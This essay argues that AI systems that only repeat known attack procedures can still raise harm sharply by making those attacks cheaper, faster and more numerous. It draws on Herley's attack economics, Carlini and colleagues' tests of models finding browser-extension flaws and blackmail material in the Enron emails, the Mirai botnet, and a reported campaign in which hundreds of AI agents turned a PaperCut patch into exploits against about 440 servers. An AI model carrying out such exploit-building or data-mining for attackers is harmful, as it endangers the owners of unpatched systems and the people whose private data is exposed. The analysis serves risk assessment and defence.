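# Scale, speed and cost of known procedures as a source of AI risk without novelty

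## The claim that a system without new ideas is a limited danger

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, and can then answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Researchers disagree about whether such models ever do anything new or only recombine what their training text contained. The dispute is mostly about intelligence, but some people argue that because language models only recombine procedures found in their training data, the danger they pose is limited.

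On the opposing view, an AI system that only carried out known procedures could still cause a step change in harm, because it would work cheaply, in many places at once and without rest. A known procedure is a method that people have already documented and used, such as exploiting a published software flaw or running a romance scam. A step change here means a rise in harm out of proportion to the change in cost, speed or number of attempts that caused it.

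### Who draws the inference

A University of Bath press release (2024) states the inference most clearly, reporting that language models cannot acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". It described experiments in which a team led by Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt gave models tasks they had never come across. The team attributed the models' successes to memory, command of language and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier work had instead credited large models with "emergent" abilities that nobody had trained into them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, concluded that people need not fear a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous".

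That conclusion follows from those experiments only if an existential danger would have to come from a skill nobody taught the model. Even then, it covers only one sort of danger, as both researchers acknowledged. Tayyar Madabushi named fake news and a heightened risk of fraud as problems that need attention now, and Gurevych said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The press release is less precise than either researcher. According to it, the team concluded that developers can keep deploying these models "without safety concerns", though the same sentence also includes the caveat that people can misuse them.

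Testing models on unfamiliar tasks is useful because when a model solves a problem whose solution appeared in its training text, an observer can't tell whether it worked out the answer or recalled it. Some researchers therefore say a model is reasoning only when it solves problems unlike those it trained on. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now the founder of AMI Labs, says in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* that models can seem to reason "when in fact they're merely regurgitating information".

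Someone can hold that view of reasoning and still think the models are dangerous, so it would be unfair to attribute the inference to everyone who holds it. LeCun came close to making it in June 2026, when, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compared language models to the printing press, as a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it, and described people who would block the models as too dangerous as medieval obscurantists. But Maddyness reported that same month that he also said the use of AI tools "does involve risks, and those risks must be mitigated". He objects to restricting access to a few companies. The printing press analogy is also weak support for the inference, since a technology that only spreads what some people already know can spread harmful knowledge too.

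Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. His paper *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* argues that language models "on their own are harmless" because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so cannot pursue a plan. This argument does not depend on novelty, and Saba explicitly sets aside the harm people do by misusing a tool. He could be entirely right without settling whether known procedures are dangerous.

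The word "only" in "only recombine" may also be misleading. In a passage on Simon Willison's weblog, the software writer Jon Udell doesn't expect language models to produce genuinely novel ideas, but he thinks such ideas are very rare anyway and that most creative acts recombine known ideas and methods. If he is right, most crimes probably do too.

### New to whom?

Something can be new to the model's training data, to the person using the model, or to the world, so a claim about novelty is incomplete without a reference point.

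Suppose a company publishes a fix for a flaw in its software, with a description of the flaw. Security specialists call this an n-day, a published flaw that stays open wherever nobody has installed the fix. Someone who could never have written an attack on the flaw gets a working one with a model's help, and uses it to break into a hospital that has not updated its systems. The attack is not new to the world, because specialists already know how to attack flaws of this kind. It may be new to the model's training data if the company published the flaw after training ended, though the data will include many similar flaws. It is completely new to the attacker, who could not have broken into the hospital a week earlier.

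A similar real case is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, which Jiwon Lim describes in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A single operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT to speed up the work and scout hundreds of servers, and achieved far more than would have been possible without these tools. But Lim calls the operator capable and notes that he or she directed every stage. She also reports that less skilled criminals often miss the mistakes in code that a model writes for them, and that groups of middling skill gain the most. This evidence from early 2026 suggests that a model could greatly increase what a person could do, but that the person still needed some skill.

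Leaving the reference point out causes real confusion. In the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company's investigators describe a network, probably Chinese, whose members asked ChatGPT basic questions about hacking tools. The investigators inferred a low level of expertise. They then noted that the answers held nothing the users couldn't have found in public resources. Both observations may be correct, but the second compares the model with everything anyone has published, and a person of low expertise may be unable to turn that material into anything. What the model added for that person is a separate question. (The choice of reference point matters again for developers' safety thresholds that mention novelty.)

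The sceptic's premise that AI systems have no new ideas is also partly out of date. Lim reports that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a flaw that nobody had reported is a new discovery, even if the search methods are old. The argument for a step change does not rely on this, because it assumes the strongest version of the sceptic's premise for the sake of argument.

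### Scale, speed and cost

Scale, speed and cost are separate quantities. Scale is the number of attempts made in a given period, speed is how quickly a single attempt runs from start to finish, and cost is the money and labor a single attempt requires.

Scale, speed and cost can each change without the others. Imagine a gang that sends 1,000 fraudulent letters a week, where each letter takes one worker an hour and costs $5. If the gang expands to ten times as many workers at the same wage, it sends 10,000 letters a week, but each still takes an hour and costs $5. If two workers instead share each letter and finish it in half an hour, speed doubles, but the weekly number and the labor cost per letter stay the same. If the gang moves to a country with lower wages, only the cost falls.

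AI often changes scale, speed and cost together, but they do harm in different ways. Cost determines which targets are worth attacking. For an attempt to pay, the target must be worth at least the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success, which we can call the break-even value. Speed matters when attackers and defenders are in a race. After a fix is released, defenders have until the first working attack on unpatched systems to install it. This period is the patch window, and Lim reports that attackers now start scanning for newly announced flaws within minutes.

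Scale matters most when each attempt will probably fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand attempts that each have a one in a thousand chance, that comes to about 63 percent. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If the same obstacle stops either every attempt or none, the chance stays at one in a thousand even after a thousand attempts. An operator can run a thousand copies of an AI agent, which is a language model set up to act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. But the copies may share the same weaknesses, and then running more of them raises the chance of success by less than the formula predicts.

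Cormac Herley calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Junk email is the familiar example. The gang's letters are not scalable, because sending ten times as many costs ten times as much.

### The argument for a step change without novelty

The case against the inference has four premises:

1. The cost of labor, rather than a lack of knowledge, holds down many harms.
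2. AI lowers that cost, or the time the work needs.
3. No other bottleneck takes over at once.
4. Defenders do not gain equally.

Therefore harm can rise in a step without novelty.

A romance scam illustrates the first premise. The method is well known, but someone has to spend a lot of time patiently messaging each victim. The premise also covers some cases where a criminal lacks knowledge. A criminal who doesn't know how to exploit a flaw could in principle hire someone who does, so the obstacle is often the price of skilled labor. For the second premise, Fortune (2026) gives a typical summary of the latest hacking-capable models: they do "at speed and scale" what used to take time and specialized knowledge.

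The third premise is where I'd expect the argument to fail most often.

A bottleneck is the step that limits the total output of a harmful activity. Suppose a propagandist can write 100 posts a day and has enough accounts to publish 150. A model that raises the writing to 10,000 posts a day raises the output only by half, to 150, because the accounts become the limit. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's cases from that February, describes a similar pattern, in which the models helped with drafting and translation, while distribution and the reach of the accounts shaped the impact.

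The fourth premise concerns the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If AI made both sides' work equally cheaper, attackers could attempt more attacks, but defenders could also stop more of them, so the result might change little.

Even if all four premises hold, harm might rise only in proportion to the fall in cost, so that halving the cost doubles the fraud. A sudden jump requires a threshold, such as a large class of victims who were previously just short of worth attacking, or software flaws that attackers can now exploit before they are patched. Because there may be no such threshold, the conclusion is only that harm can jump. The premises are also separate empirical claims that need to be tested one by one in each field. Cheap labor might matter a great deal for attacks on known software flaws and hardly at all for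 propaganda that nobody reads.

### One finding, read as reassurance and as warning

OpenAI regularly reports on the accounts it bans for abuse. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in their introduction to the October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from the company's models. The full report (OpenAI, 2025) describes the cases. One group of Chinese-language operators wanted to make fewer language errors in phishing emails and fix their code faster. Every scam operation that OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly for scale and efficiency. One scam center, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organize its schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

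The investigators presented this as fairly good news. According to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Michael Flossman of OpenAI told reporters that his team had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case. His colleague Ben Nimmo was a little more guarded, adding that in AI "evolution moves fast".

Lim draws a more worrying conclusion from almost the same finding. She writes in the CSIS article that the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods of attack "faster, cheaper, and more accessible", and that defenders who fixate on AI-made zero-days are preparing for the wrong threat. The absence of a new type of attack reassured OpenAI's investigators. Lim also sees "a change in timelines, not in type", but the timelines concern her because defenders have relied on attacks taking time and effort, and they are losing that advantage.

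Neither side knows how much AI has increased total harm, which would settle the matter. Lim cites the security company CrowdStrike's report of an 89 percent increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by adversaries who use AI. But that figure would rise as existing attackers adopted AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed flat. OpenAI's investigators can see what happens on their own platform but often cannot verify what happens elsewhere. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would be running models locally, where AI companies cannot monitor them.

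In its October report, OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams, which bears on the fourth premise. This is encouraging, but the estimate counts uses, and a single scam message can go out to thousands of phones while a wary recipient's check usually protects one person. The OpenAI reports and Lim's article support the second premise fairly well and leave the third and fourth open.

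### A precedent without AI

Harm once jumped in this way without AI. In September 2016, Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control), began knocking large internet services offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reconstructs its growth from seven months of measurements. Mirai searched the internet for home routers, cameras and video recorders and tried to log in with a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory defaults that the owners had never changed. It took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and reached about 600,000 at its peak. Its victims included the hosting company OVH, which reported a flood of more than one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

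Guessing default passwords was an old method. BASHLITE, an earlier family of malicious software, had done it with six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's new engineering went into speed and scale, giving it a longer list and a much faster way of scanning for devices. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" can capture enough weak devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

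The threshold in this case is the website's capacity. The site runs more or less normally until the flood of traffic exceeds that capacity, and then it goes down. Ten thousand hijacked cameras may therefore have no effect on a target that several hundred thousand can take offline.

The other premises also fit reasonably well. Nobody could have logged in to all those devices by hand, but software made each login nearly effortless. There was no second bottleneck, because the devices were plentiful and online. The defenders had no comparable shortcut, since many of the devices had little means of receiving security updates. Mirai also illustrates "new to the person" at scale. After its source code appeared on a hacker forum at the end of September 2016, competing operators built dozens of variants, one of which caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom that November.

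But ordinary software was enough for Mirai, because every login attempt was much like the last. Romance scams and intrusions into unfamiliar networks require someone to read each response and adjust, and until recently only a paid person could do that. If AI agents bring a step change of their own, it will probably come from making this kind of work cheap.

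## How a lower cost per attempt changes which attacks are worth making

In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to fall victim to an attack in any given year. Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) proposes that most people escape because attacking them one by one would cost more than it brought in. If that is right, careless people are protected largely by the cost of an attacker's labor, and a tool that lowers that cost removes some of that protection.

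### Why most careless people escape harm

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley points out that most internet users never meet a determined attacker, one who tries every available method until something works. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The traditional textbook model, in which one defender faces one such attacker and has to block everything, therefore can't describe every user's situation at once.

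For attackers who want money, Herley says, a target is worth attacking only if

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attempt, counting failures, and C is the cost per attempt, including finding the victim and turning stolen access into money. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a success brings in *V*, the average gain is *pV*, and the condition becomes *V* > *C*/*p*, where *C*/*p* is the break-even value. Even someone with no defenses, for whom *p* is 1, is safe from this attacker if the attacker could take less than *C* from them.

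Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", though people often treat the cost of committing cybercrime as too small to matter. He argues that if attempts were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and junk email would drown out all other traffic.

The same notation makes his idea of a scalable attack exact. If C(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, an attack is scalable when

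C(2*N*) ≪ 2 · C(*N*)

so that doubling the number of people adds very little to the bill, as with junk email. In a non-scalable attack, such as the gang's fraudulent letters, C(*N*) ∝ *N*, and the bill grows in proportion to the number of people.

Herley says in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible". But only a minority of attack types are scalable, and a campaign that reaches millions of people also alerts defenders. An attacker who spends effort on each person reaches far fewer people and has to pick those worth much more than average. Where value is very unequal, hardly anyone is worth that much. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* says, for example, that fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States are richer than average.

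A language model can now do some of the per-victim work that made attacks non-scalable, such as finding out where someone went to school. Each target then costs less, but the attack still isn't scalable by Herley's definition, because each target uses computing that somebody has to pay for, and twice as many targets cost twice as much. Herley notes that any cost of this kind, however small, breaks the condition for scalability, and he mentions an old proposal to deter junk email by putting a small charge on it. The cost of running a model works much like that charge, so how much it deters attackers depends on how small it gets.

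The thousand-to-one ratio may also stop protecting people, since it counts only human attackers. According to an October 2026 article by Jason Li and Lynette Bye for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Most of those agents will presumably do legitimate work. But if criminals can rent agents to carry out attacks, the number of attacks will depend more on what the agents cost to rent than on how many criminals there are.

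This supports the premise that the cost of labor limits many harms, but less firmly than the simple formula suggests. Herley infers the role of cost from attacks that did not happen, and *C* includes costs other than labor. He thinks choosing profitable victims and cashing out are often harder than breaking in, and a model that writes messages cheaply may help with neither.

### A hundredfold fall in cost

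An invented example shows what cheaper attempts could do. Imagine 100 million potential targets whose value to a criminal follows a power law, meaning that most values are small and a few are enormous. The least valuable target is worth $10, and the share of targets worth more than *v* dollars is (10/*v*)^1.5. An exponent higher than 1.5 would make very valuable targets rarer. The criminal can see what each target is worth, succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, and takes the target's whole value when he succeeds.

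If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 1% of the time, a target must be worth at least $5,000 for the attacker to break even. About 8,900 targets are worth that much, and about 89 of them fall victim. If the cost drops to $0.50, the break-even value drops to $50. About 8.9 million targets then qualify and about 89,000 fall victim, a thousand times as many.

The criminal's takings rise much less, from about $1.3 million to about $13 million, because the average victim loses less. With an exponent of 1.5, the average target above any threshold is worth three times the threshold, so the average loss is $15,000 in the expensive case and $150 in the cheap one. The criminal also spends ten times as much on attempts, so his profit rises from about $0.9 million to about $8.9 million.

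In general, if the cost per attempt falls by a factor of *k* and the exponent is *α*, the number of victims rises by a factor of *k*^*α*. Each victim is worth 1/*k* as much on average, so total takings rise by a factor of *k*^(*α* − 1). With *k* = 100 and *α* = 1.5, the number of victims rises by a factor of 1,000 and takings rise by a factor of 10.

Whether this is a step change depends on what one counts. The number of victims rises ten times more than the cost fell, which is out of proportion, but takings rise ten times less. A bank that tracks its fraud losses would report a serious but manageable increase, while a police force that has to open a file for every complaint would be overwhelmed. Takings can also understate the harm. A criminal who shuts down a clinic's computers may earn only a few thousand dollars while doing far more harm to the patients.

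No large group of victims sits just below the old break-even value in this example. There are simply more and more people at every step down the distribution, and that is enough to make the number of victims rise faster than the cost falls, so long as the exponent is above 1. How much faster depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Victims at $50 an attempt | Victims at $0.50 | Takings at $50 | Takings at $0.50 |
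|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,070 | 170,000 | $59 million | $94 million |
| 1.5 | 89 | 89,000 | $1.3 million | $13 million |
| 2 | 4 | 40,000 | $40,000 | $4 million |

When the exponent is close to 1, a few very rich targets hold most of the value, and they were already worth attacking at $50 an attempt. Cheaper attempts add many poorer victims but not much money. When the exponent is 2, almost nobody was worth attacking at $50, and cheaper attempts create a business that didn't exist before.

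If the whole distribution of American wealth followed a power law, Herley's figure would imply an exponent of about 1.02, and a hundredfold fall in cost per attempt would raise takings by only about a tenth. But criminals can rarely take everything a person owns. If a scam brings in a few hundred dollars from almost anyone it works on, rich or poor, then targets differ much less in value to the scammer than in wealth, and a fall in cost raises takings by more. The right exponent probably differs for each kind of attack.

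The number of victims also has a limit. At 10 cents an attempt, the break-even value is $10, so every target is worth attacking and about a million people fall victim. Lowering the cost further increases the criminal's profit but adds no new targets, though he might use the savings to try the same people again.

The result is different if the criminal can't tell what each target is worth. The average target is worth $30, so an average attempt brings in 30 cents. He attacks nobody when an attempt costs $50, or even $0.50, but at 29 cents it pays to attack everyone. A tiny drop in cost, from just above 30 cents to just below, therefore raises the number of people he attacks from zero to a million. Real criminals know something about their targets but not everything, so their response to falling costs is probably somewhere between the smooth case and this sudden jump.

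### Breadth and depth at once

In May 2025 Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested whether the language models of the time could already change these sums. They use a toy model of an attack's worth:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw. This formula adds a one-time cost, which the attacker pays before the first victim, to the cost per target in Herley's condition. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on popular software. The researchers estimate that if finding a flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect any profit.

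For the same reason, attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one target, such as a bank, and hitting millions of people with something crude. Ransomware attackers usually take the second approach, encrypting victims' files and demanding payment to restore them. They can treat every victim identically because everybody wants their files back, even though a particular victim might pay far more to keep one embarrassing email private. Finding that email used to require a person to read the victim's mail.

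Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make attacks both broad and deep. To test whether a model could find flaws, they picked 200 Chrome browser extensions (small add-on programs) with fewer than 1,000 users each, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and report any weaknesses. It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium. The flaws were previously unknown but of a familiar type.

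Running the model on all 200 extensions cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. The researchers judged that this was still too expensive for a criminal. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 for reports of this type of flaw, and a flaw that exposes fewer than a thousand people is presumably worth far less.

The $270 also leaves out the researchers' labor. Of the 54 reports, 35 were false alarms, and the model could not yet do the checking itself. If a skilled person earning $50 an hour spent an hour on each report (both numbers are guesses), the checking would cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. The paper argues that criminals can tolerate a model's mistakes, because if 10 percent of attempts fail, the attack loses only 10 percent of its value. This is true when a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but less so when a person has to find out which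 attempts failed. The researchers expect the cost of checking to approach zero once models can test their own findings.

They reported the flaws to the developers. One replied and fixed the extension. The others did not respond, which suggests that little-used software often has nobody maintaining it.

In the second set of tests, the researchers examined what a model could do with stolen data. They used half a million emails, public for two decades, sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Conventional software for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of the items it flagged were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 percent wrong. The conventional software cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost between $60 and $100. The researchers estimate that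 the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents, assuming that somebody removes the errors for free.

Conventional software could not attempt the other Enron test. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails as a group and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. Without further help, it worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. The model had to connect hints scattered over many messages, such as domestic errands discussed with one woman and secret meetings with another.

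Running that test on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 or so per employee. If the affair were the only secret worth paying to hide, the blackmailer would need to collect several thousand dollars from one person to recover what he spent reading 150 people's mail. Carlini thinks the yield could be much higher than one in 150. In a passage that Willison quoted in November 2025, Carlini argues that almost everyone has something on their computer that would serve for blackmail, whether an affair, a lie on a résumé or cheating at school. This is plausible, but the Enron test doesn't establish it, and people wouldn't necessarily pay thousands of dollars to keep such a secret.

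The cost per find varied widely in the other tests. A model listened to 680 Enron audio recordings for at most $15 and picked out three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, which comes to around $5 per find. Searching a million images from the web, at about a cent each, turned up 12 that contained real financial information, or more than $800 per find. The price of reading a file is a poor predictor of whether an attack is profitable, because the cost per find depends on how rare the valuable files are.

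The researchers say some of their attacks are "still too expensive to scale widely today" and base their warning on the expectation that models will get cheaper.

Models have since become more capable. Carlini and colleagues wrote that models were not yet good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, but less than a year later Claude Mythos was finding them, as Lim reported. This weakens the assumption that cheap automated attacks will stay confined to obscure programs. It is harder to say whether the attacks have become profitable. In November 2025 Carlini still described tailored blackmail as a future possibility, and his prediction depends on how much the work costs.

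### Does the cost of a finished task fall?

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at roughly $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that, even with model performance held fixed, the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

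But a criminal pays for the whole attempt, and newer models often use many more tokens on each one. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens rises tenfold, the attempt costs five times as much.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a standard test by the price of those tokens at the time. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover difficult science questions, competition mathematics and fixing real software bugs. For the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

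Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of between three and 18 per year, because the newest models are bigger and reason at greater length. Someone who wants only last year's performance still pays much less than they would have a year ago.

The argument about known procedures depends only on the falling price. A criminal who wants to repeat something a model could already do last year needs only the cheapest model that still works. Gundlach and colleagues also find that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for much of the cheaper end of the market. An attacker who uses one doesn't have to worry about a company closing his account.

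But the decline is uneven. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The price of simple work may have little further to fall. Fixing software bugs is the test closest to hacking, but the estimate for it is much less certain because the researchers had only 21 prices, from 19 models.

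In an Epoch AI study, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found an even faster decline. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across different models and settings, and estimate that the cost has fallen about thirteenfold per year since 2023. Roodman and Bye repeated that figure in a September 2026 Epoch AI article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

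Zhu (2026) is much more cautious in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu builds a price index like those statisticians use for computers, combining more than 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval roughly 10 to 59 percent). All of that decline came from better models being released at similar prices, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu finds no reliable trend in the price per completed task and withdraws a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper.

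A fall of 40 percent is a factor of only 1.7, far less than five, ten or thirteen. Most of the gap probably comes from measuring different things. Zhu averages over all models on sale, including poor-value ones, while the other two studies follow the cheapest model that can do the job. An attacker would look for that model too, so their method suits this question better. Even so, Zhu reports that the cheapest models in the index fell in price more slowly than those studies found, over a mostly later period.

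The lack of a per-task trend in Zhu's data is also not strong evidence against the other studies. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. Together, the studies suggest that the cost of a fixed task has fallen steeply since 2023, but the pace over the past year is uncertain.

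If the decline in cost that Gundlach and colleagues measured also held for searching for flaws, the survey of browser extensions that cost $270 in May 2025 would have cost between $27 and $54 a year later. It may not have held, because attacks don't come with answer keys as test questions do. Carlini and colleagues give one direct comparison on a criminal task, finding passwords in the Enron emails. The small model GPT-4o mini did better than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

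Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that current frontier models do tasks at the limit of their ability for roughly 3 percent of what a human would cost. These are tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Redwood also says that the cost relative to a human has not risen as these tasks have got longer. This comparison is separate from the fall in cost from one year's models to the next, which doesn't show whether a model is cheaper than a person.

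In the invented example, 3 percent of $50 is $1.50 an attempt, which gives a break-even value of $150 and about 17,000 victims. If the model succeeded only half as often as the human, the break-even value would double to $300 and the number of victims would fall to about 3,000. Both numbers are far above 89, but the result depends heavily on the success rate, which can't be worked out from prices alone. The saving would also be smaller for crimes that use cheap labor, because METR's tasks are largely software work and a scam center worker who sends messages costs much less than a software engineer.

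Some of the strongest claims about cost come from companies with something to sell. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that organizations have relied on "attacker scarcity". For example, a software company with 50 employees rarely faces expert intruders because the experts have richer targets. This is Herley's argument applied to skilled labor, and it is a good one. Irregular adds that a model can change the economics without carrying out a whole attack, by speeding up the steps that used to wait for a specialist.

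But Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, so it benefits when developers and their customers take the danger seriously. The article says that AI lowers the cost of attacks but gives no cost for any attack, with or without AI. Its evidence is that models now solve hard test problems, including one that requires finding a weakness in an unusual digital signature scheme and forging signatures. This is evidence of skill, but a model could solve such a problem and still cost more than the specialist it replaces. Irregular also says that defense "must hold everywhere", which is close to the textbook picture that Herley rejected on the grounds that most targets never face an attacker willing to try everything.

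The cost of an attempt may fall by a smaller factor than the cost of labor. Suppose that in the invented example $45 of the $50 pays for labor and $5 pays for things a model can't make cheaper, such as phone numbers, online accounts and rented servers. If labor became free, an attempt would still cost $5 and the break-even value would be $500. About 2,800 people would fall victim, some thirty times as many as before but far fewer than 89,000. After that, better or cheaper models would increase the number only if they raised the success rate.

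## Known software flaws attacked fast and everywhere at once

Usually, somebody discovers a flaw in a program, the maker writes and publishes a fix, and the people who run the program install it. The maker publishes the fix on a single day, but thousands of owners each decide when to install it. Some do it that evening, others take months, and a few never do it.

A published software fix protects the people who install it, but it can reveal the flaw to attackers and so puts everyone else at greater risk. Anyone can check the old version against the new one, and the lines that changed tend to show where the flaw is. The Hindustan Times compares this to a game of spot the difference. Software makers can't prevent this by keeping quiet about the repair, because they have to distribute the new code to protect anyone.

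People who are slow to install patches have had some protection because turning a patch into an attack is tedious and takes skill. Someone has to compare the patched and unpatched versions, understand the change and build an attack that works on real machines. The labor this takes is a large part of why owners had any time to patch. According to the Hindustan Times, Google says attackers now use AI for both the comparison and the building. Known flaws suit language models well because a model mainly needs to read the two versions and the maker's notes to attack a known flaw (an n-day), whereas it has to search a whole program to find an unknown one (a zero-day).

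Attackers may not need the finished fix to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw once he told them roughly what it was about, well before the public fix was available. In a similar case involving PHP, a programming language behind many websites, a video of an attack and an early copy of the repaired code were circulating before the official fix came out on October 21, 2026.

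### What a few weeks are worth

A hypothetical example shows how much an attacker gains by being early. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days, so the share still unpatched after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/30). An attack ready on day 4 can reach 91 percent of the machines, and one ready on day 30 can reach 50 percent. Speed alone nearly doubles the exposure, because the flaw and the method are the same in both cases.

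The gain depends heavily on how quickly owners install fixes:

| Attack ready on | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 7 days | Half fixed every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 23% open | 0.2% open | almost none |
| Day 30 | 50% open | 5% open | almost none |
| Day 4 | 91% open | 67% open | 6% open |
| Day 1 | 98% open | 91% open | 50% open |

Moving the attack from day 30 to day 4 makes it 7.5 times faster. Where owners are slow, exposure rises by a factor of only 1.8, because half of their machines would still have been open on day 30. Where owners fix half of their machines every week, exposure rises by a factor of about 13. By this measure, the sharp increase affects fairly careful organizations, whose weekly routine used to be good enough.

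Agencies have started to ask for much faster routines. In May 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, told organizations to fix flaws under active attack on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible", the Hindustan Times reports. (Whether they can manage that is part of the question of whether defenders gain as much as attackers.)

Real owners don't install fixes along a smooth curve. Some machines never get a fix because the maker has stopped supporting them. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in a cyberattack in October were no longer supported. An attacker gains nothing by attacking early if the machine will still be vulnerable in five years.

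An early attacker also has to reach the open machines before their owners patch them. In the slow case with 1,000 machines, an attacker who can break into ten a day by hand gets into about 330 before he runs out of open machines if he starts on day 30, and about 490 if he starts on day 4. If he starts on day 4 and can hit every machine at once, he gets into about 910. Speed alone raises the number of victims by about half, while speed and scale together nearly triple it.

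### The PaperCut campaign

The clearest real case so far is an attack on PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage their printers. On August 27, 2026, its maker published fixes for two flaws that together let an outsider without a password run commands on the server. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that these were emergency fixes because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The flaws were therefore zero-days when first exploited but had become n-days by the time later attackers used them.

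GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract attackers, had been watching one latecomer's internet address since early July. It describes him as a single actor, likely a Russian speaker. On the afternoon of August 31 he created an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's notice and both versions of the program. His agents compared the versions, wrote attack code and tested it. They broke into their first real victim, in Australia, just under four hours after he started, and had full control of the victim's network a little over two hours later.

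The main campaign began the next morning. The agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2 they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise could identify 395 of the organizations that the servers belonged to, but not the rest. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational bodies, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

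The attacker ran hundreds of agents in Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a model write and run code. The agents used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The attacker gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, but they didn't always follow it, and 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list.

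The attacker looked for attack code that others had published, and his agents then wrote new code of their own. Almost nothing else in the attack was new. The flaws were public, the agents' other tools were freely available, and one of their routes to full control used flaws from 2021 that the victims had never fixed. Even if language models only recombine known procedures, they could still have carried out this attack, which put an intruder inside 395 organizations.

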